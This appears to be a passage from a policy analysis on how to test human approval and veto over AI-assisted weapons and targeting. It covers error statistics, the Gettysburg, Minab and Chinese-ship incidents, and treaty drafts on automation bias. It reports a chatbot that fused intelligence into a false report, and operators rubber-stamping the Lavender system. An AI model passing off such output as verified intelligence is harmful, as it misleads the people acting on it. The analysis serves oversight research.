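Experiments with short missions probably underestimate both missed engagements under approval and wrongful ones under veto, because operators have little time to get bored. This is mostly an inference from research on long watches in general, since no published experiment appears to have compared the two modes over several hours. A direct test could use four-hour watches with one seeded error at a random time. Distinguishing catch rates of 80% and 60% would take about 80 watches per mode, or 640 hours in total. It would cost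 less to insert test aircraft into the screens of crews on routine training watches, with the launchers disconnected. Airports similarly project images of fake weapons onto X-rays of real luggage.

Frequent seeded errors probably inflate catch rates under both approval and veto. Nobody has shown which mode's catch rate falls more steeply as errors become rarer, so the direction of the bias in the comparison is unknown.

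It is also very hard to show that any arrangement is safe, because errors are rare. In 2003, Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in about 41,000 sorties, or roughly one in 20,000. If operators make no wrongful engagements in *n* independent trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n* (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). It would take about 60,000 flawless trials to show that a new arrangement did better than Patriot. The Defense Science Board noted that, with some 60 batteries deployed, Patriots may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very unlikely failure could be expected to happen.

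Testers can better estimate how often friendly aircraft would be attacked by measuring two rates separately. They can replay recorded flights through the software, without any people, to find out how often it recommends attacking a friendly aircraft. They can then run an experiment to measure how often operators let such a recommendation through. If the software makes this mistake on 1 flight in 10,000 and operators let 40% of the mistakes through, the combined rate is 1 in 25,000 flights. The 40% should come from the first error each participant meets.

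### Fear, commanders and enemies

In real operations, fear of killing civilians would make operators slower to attack, and fear for their own lives would make them quicker. The crews in the Tornado and Vincennes cases believed they were under attack. Such crews will probably approve a recommendation quickly, much as if the weapon fired by default, so experiments may overstate how much protection approval gives in self-defence. For a drone crew far from the target, experiments could instead understate it. A few shootdowns are weak evidence for either claim.

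Experimenters can't put participants in danger, but they can vary the penalty for each type of mistake. One group could lose most of its bonus for wrongful engagements, and another for letting missiles through. If approval does better in one group and veto in the other, fear in real operations would probably also affect which does better.

Most experiments test one operator, whereas a real crew belongs to a chain of command. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for an anti-ship cruise missile and shot it down during a Houthi attack, TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports. Someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit. According to the Navy investigation quoted in Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos*, the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first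 report of an engagement.

Delay in consulting headquarters is more likely to cause wrongful engagements under veto, because an order to stop has to reach the weapon before the review window closes. Under approval, the same delay postpones the launch and may let an enemy through. If the exchange with headquarters takes 40 seconds, a 100-second window leaves 60 seconds for everything else. Single-operator experiments leave out this delay, so they probably make veto look safer and approval look faster than they would be in service.

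A chain of command also gives more people a chance to notice a mistake, though each may assume that someone else has checked. If two people each catch 70% of errors independently, together they miss 9%. If the second person relaxes and catches only 30%, they miss 21%. Experimenters could measure this effect with three-person crews in which an actor sometimes reports the wrong altitude, as happened on the Vincennes.

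Simulated enemies usually follow a script, while real ones can learn what a battery does when its operator doesn't respond, and exploit it. They could flood a battery under approval with decoys so that real missiles go unreviewed, or fly close to airliners so that a battery under veto hits one. Scripted missions therefore probably overstate how well both modes perform, and which mode a real enemy would degrade more depends on what that enemy wants. Deception can also fool the software and the operator together. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026), who led a Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, describes authorising fire that wounded two Rangers when every source of information agreed. In a more realistic test, a human opponent who knows which mode is in force would control the hostile aircraft and earn money for getting through or for provoking a wrongful engagement.

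### AI targeting in the 2026 war with Iran

In the first 24 hours of the war, American forces hit more than 1,000 targets, and software generated hundreds of strike coordinates, according to Washington Post reporting cited by Military Times. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) identifies the software as Palantir's Maven Smart System, a command-and-control system. These reports describe AI as support for targeting and don't show that it chose or attacked targets by itself.

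One strike that day hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. People briefed on the preliminary findings told CNN that US Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated intelligence, which did not show the school. The Decoder, drawing on Los Angeles Times reporting, says the military missed a note identifying a target as a school. The published reports did not establish whether a person checked the target or what part Maven played. This evidence is therefore not enough to count the strike as an AI error, and outdated intelligence could also mislead a team that used no AI.

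The strike raises a practical point about approval, which is that a person who checks a recommendation against the database that produced it will find that the two agree, even if the database is years out of date. An experiment could include such a case by placing the correct information in a second source, such as a recent photograph, and recording how many operators look for it. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's Maven project, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had withered as a career over two decades, which would leave fewer people able to check that intelligence.

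### A false report about a Chinese ship

On 18 September 2026, Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, reported for CNN that the military had circulated a false report that spring about a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The report said the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, summarises what four anonymous sources told CNN:

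1. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest.
2. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo.
3. The analyst used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report.
4. Aircraft took off and armed personnel prepared to board.
5. Officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, found the error and stopped the operation.

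The military has not publicly confirmed this account. *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN, and that Central Command did not immediately respond to a request for comment. The claim that the episode "almost started a war" comes from one source. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026) notes that CNN also could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system.

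To Keating, the incident looks like a textbook case of automation bias. That is plausible, but it isn't clear from the published accounts what other evidence the analyst had. The later readers had a different problem, because the report's familiar format apparently made the chatbot's answer look like ordinary intelligence work. They might have judged the claim soundly if they had known where it came from.

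The plan was to board a ship, which is not an engagement in the sense used here, and the incident can't show whether approval works better than veto. It does show a person catching an error before the operation went ahead, though only after aircraft were in the air. An experimenter could give two groups of officers the same false report, tell only one group that a chatbot had produced its main claim, and compare how many in each group ask to see the underlying evidence. Both groups should also receive true reports, to check whether the label makes officers reject those too.

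### Does speed leave time for judgment?

Critics argue that AI produces targets so quickly that human approval becomes nominal. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval might not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. Keating cites an investigation by the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine into Lavender, a system that identified suspected Hamas members. The investigation alleged that Israeli personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for the system early in the Gaza war, despite evidence that as many as 10% of its identifications were wrong.

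The number of strikes alone doesn't prove the critics' claim that human approval was nominal. One person reviewing a thousand targets in sequence over 24 hours would have about 86 seconds for each. Fifty teams sharing the work would have 72 minutes for each, and planners may have reviewed many targets before the war began. Testing the claim requires data on the review time per target and the share of recommendations that people rejected.

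Faster processing can leave people more time to think, but only if the number of targets does not rise too much. Suppose a team has eight hours for a target and spends six of them gathering information. If software cuts the gathering to one hour, the time for judgment rises from two hours to seven. But if headquarters then asks for four times as many targets, each gets two hours, including one for judgment, which is half the original amount. Faster software can also run more checks. According to Keating, Palantir changed Maven after the Minab strike so that it re-reviews the underlying intelligence before making recommendations.

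Both arguments can therefore be right, depending on how commanders use the time they save. Faster software also adds little review time when the target's speed sets the limit. For the air-defence battery, cutting the software's classification time from 20 seconds to 5 would lengthen the review window only from 100 seconds to 115. An experiment could give two groups the same faster software, keep the number of targets constant for the first group, and raise it for the second until the time per target returns to its old level. If only the first group becomes more accurate, the benefit came from the extra time and would disappear if commanders filled that time with more targets.

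### What policy asks testers to show

American policy already requires reviewers to verify that a weapon's interface, training and doctrine allow appropriate human judgment. States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. An expert group spent three years drafting possible elements of an agreement.

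The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (18 December 2025) says that states should test weapons, including with "realistic simulations of their use in operational environments", and take measures to "prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". A July 2026 draft went further on testing, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). It called for tests in realistic and variable environments, and for identification, selection and engagement functions that are adequately predictable and reliable. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to keep the references to bias.

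The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. At a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties, Austria said that a few delegations had made last-minute changes and that important paragraphs had disappeared. The December wording therefore shows what the experts were considering, and anyone quoting its clause on automation bias should check it against the adopted report.

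Some governments also read the final report as leaving the choice of supervision mode open. Turkey said the report's references to "control and human judgment" should not be read as requiring constant direct human control, according to a United Nations transcript. Russia said states should decide the forms and methods of control for themselves.

ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the review conference in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), published by an advocacy group, says that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". A reference to prohibitions and restrictions also disappeared overnight. The decision starts work on international rules but doesn't yet require any testing.

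An experiment could verify some of the December draft's demands, and only parts of others:

| Demand | What an experiment could measure | What would remain open |
|---|---|---|
| Operators and commanders understand the weapon's capabilities and limits | Whether they correctly predict how it will handle new cases | Cases that nobody thought to include |
| Measures against automation bias | Wrong recommendations rejected and right ones accepted, with and without the measure | How much bias is acceptable |
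| Understandable interfaces | How quickly operators find the evidence against a wrong recommendation | Performance after months of routine use |
| Timely deactivation | Time from the decision to stop until the weapon stops, under heavy load | Failures of equipment that the simulator doesn't include |
| Effects that those responsible can anticipate | Whether their forecasts match the results of simulated missions | Enemies and places unlike the simulated ones |
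| Context-appropriate human judgement and control | Share of attacks a person reviewed, and how often that changed the outcome | Whether that amount is appropriate |
| Human accountability | Whether the records show who decided what | Who is legally responsible |

Stop Killer Robots, a campaign for a treaty, argues that simulations could not reliably test more complex systems. This is a fair objection to any claim that a weapon is safe everywhere, but a weaker one to a narrower claim, for example that operators handling eight aircraft can stop a particular weapon within ten seconds.

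The draft covers weapons that identify, select and engage targets "without intervention by a human operator in the execution of these tasks". A weapon that waits for human approval appears to fall outside this description, so the clause on automation bias would not apply to it. This gap matters because the Tornado was destroyed after a decision by a crew who trusted the computer.

The clause also sets no threshold, so a state could claim to comply after adding one slide to a training course. A tester could make the clause verifiable by requiring, for example, that a measure raise the share of wrong recommendations operators reject from 60% to 80%, while lowering the share of right ones they accept by less than five percentage points. With 80% power and independent trials, testing the first requirement would take about 80 wrong recommendations with the measure and 80 without it. Testing the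 second would take about 235 right recommendations in each group, if operators normally accept 95% of them.
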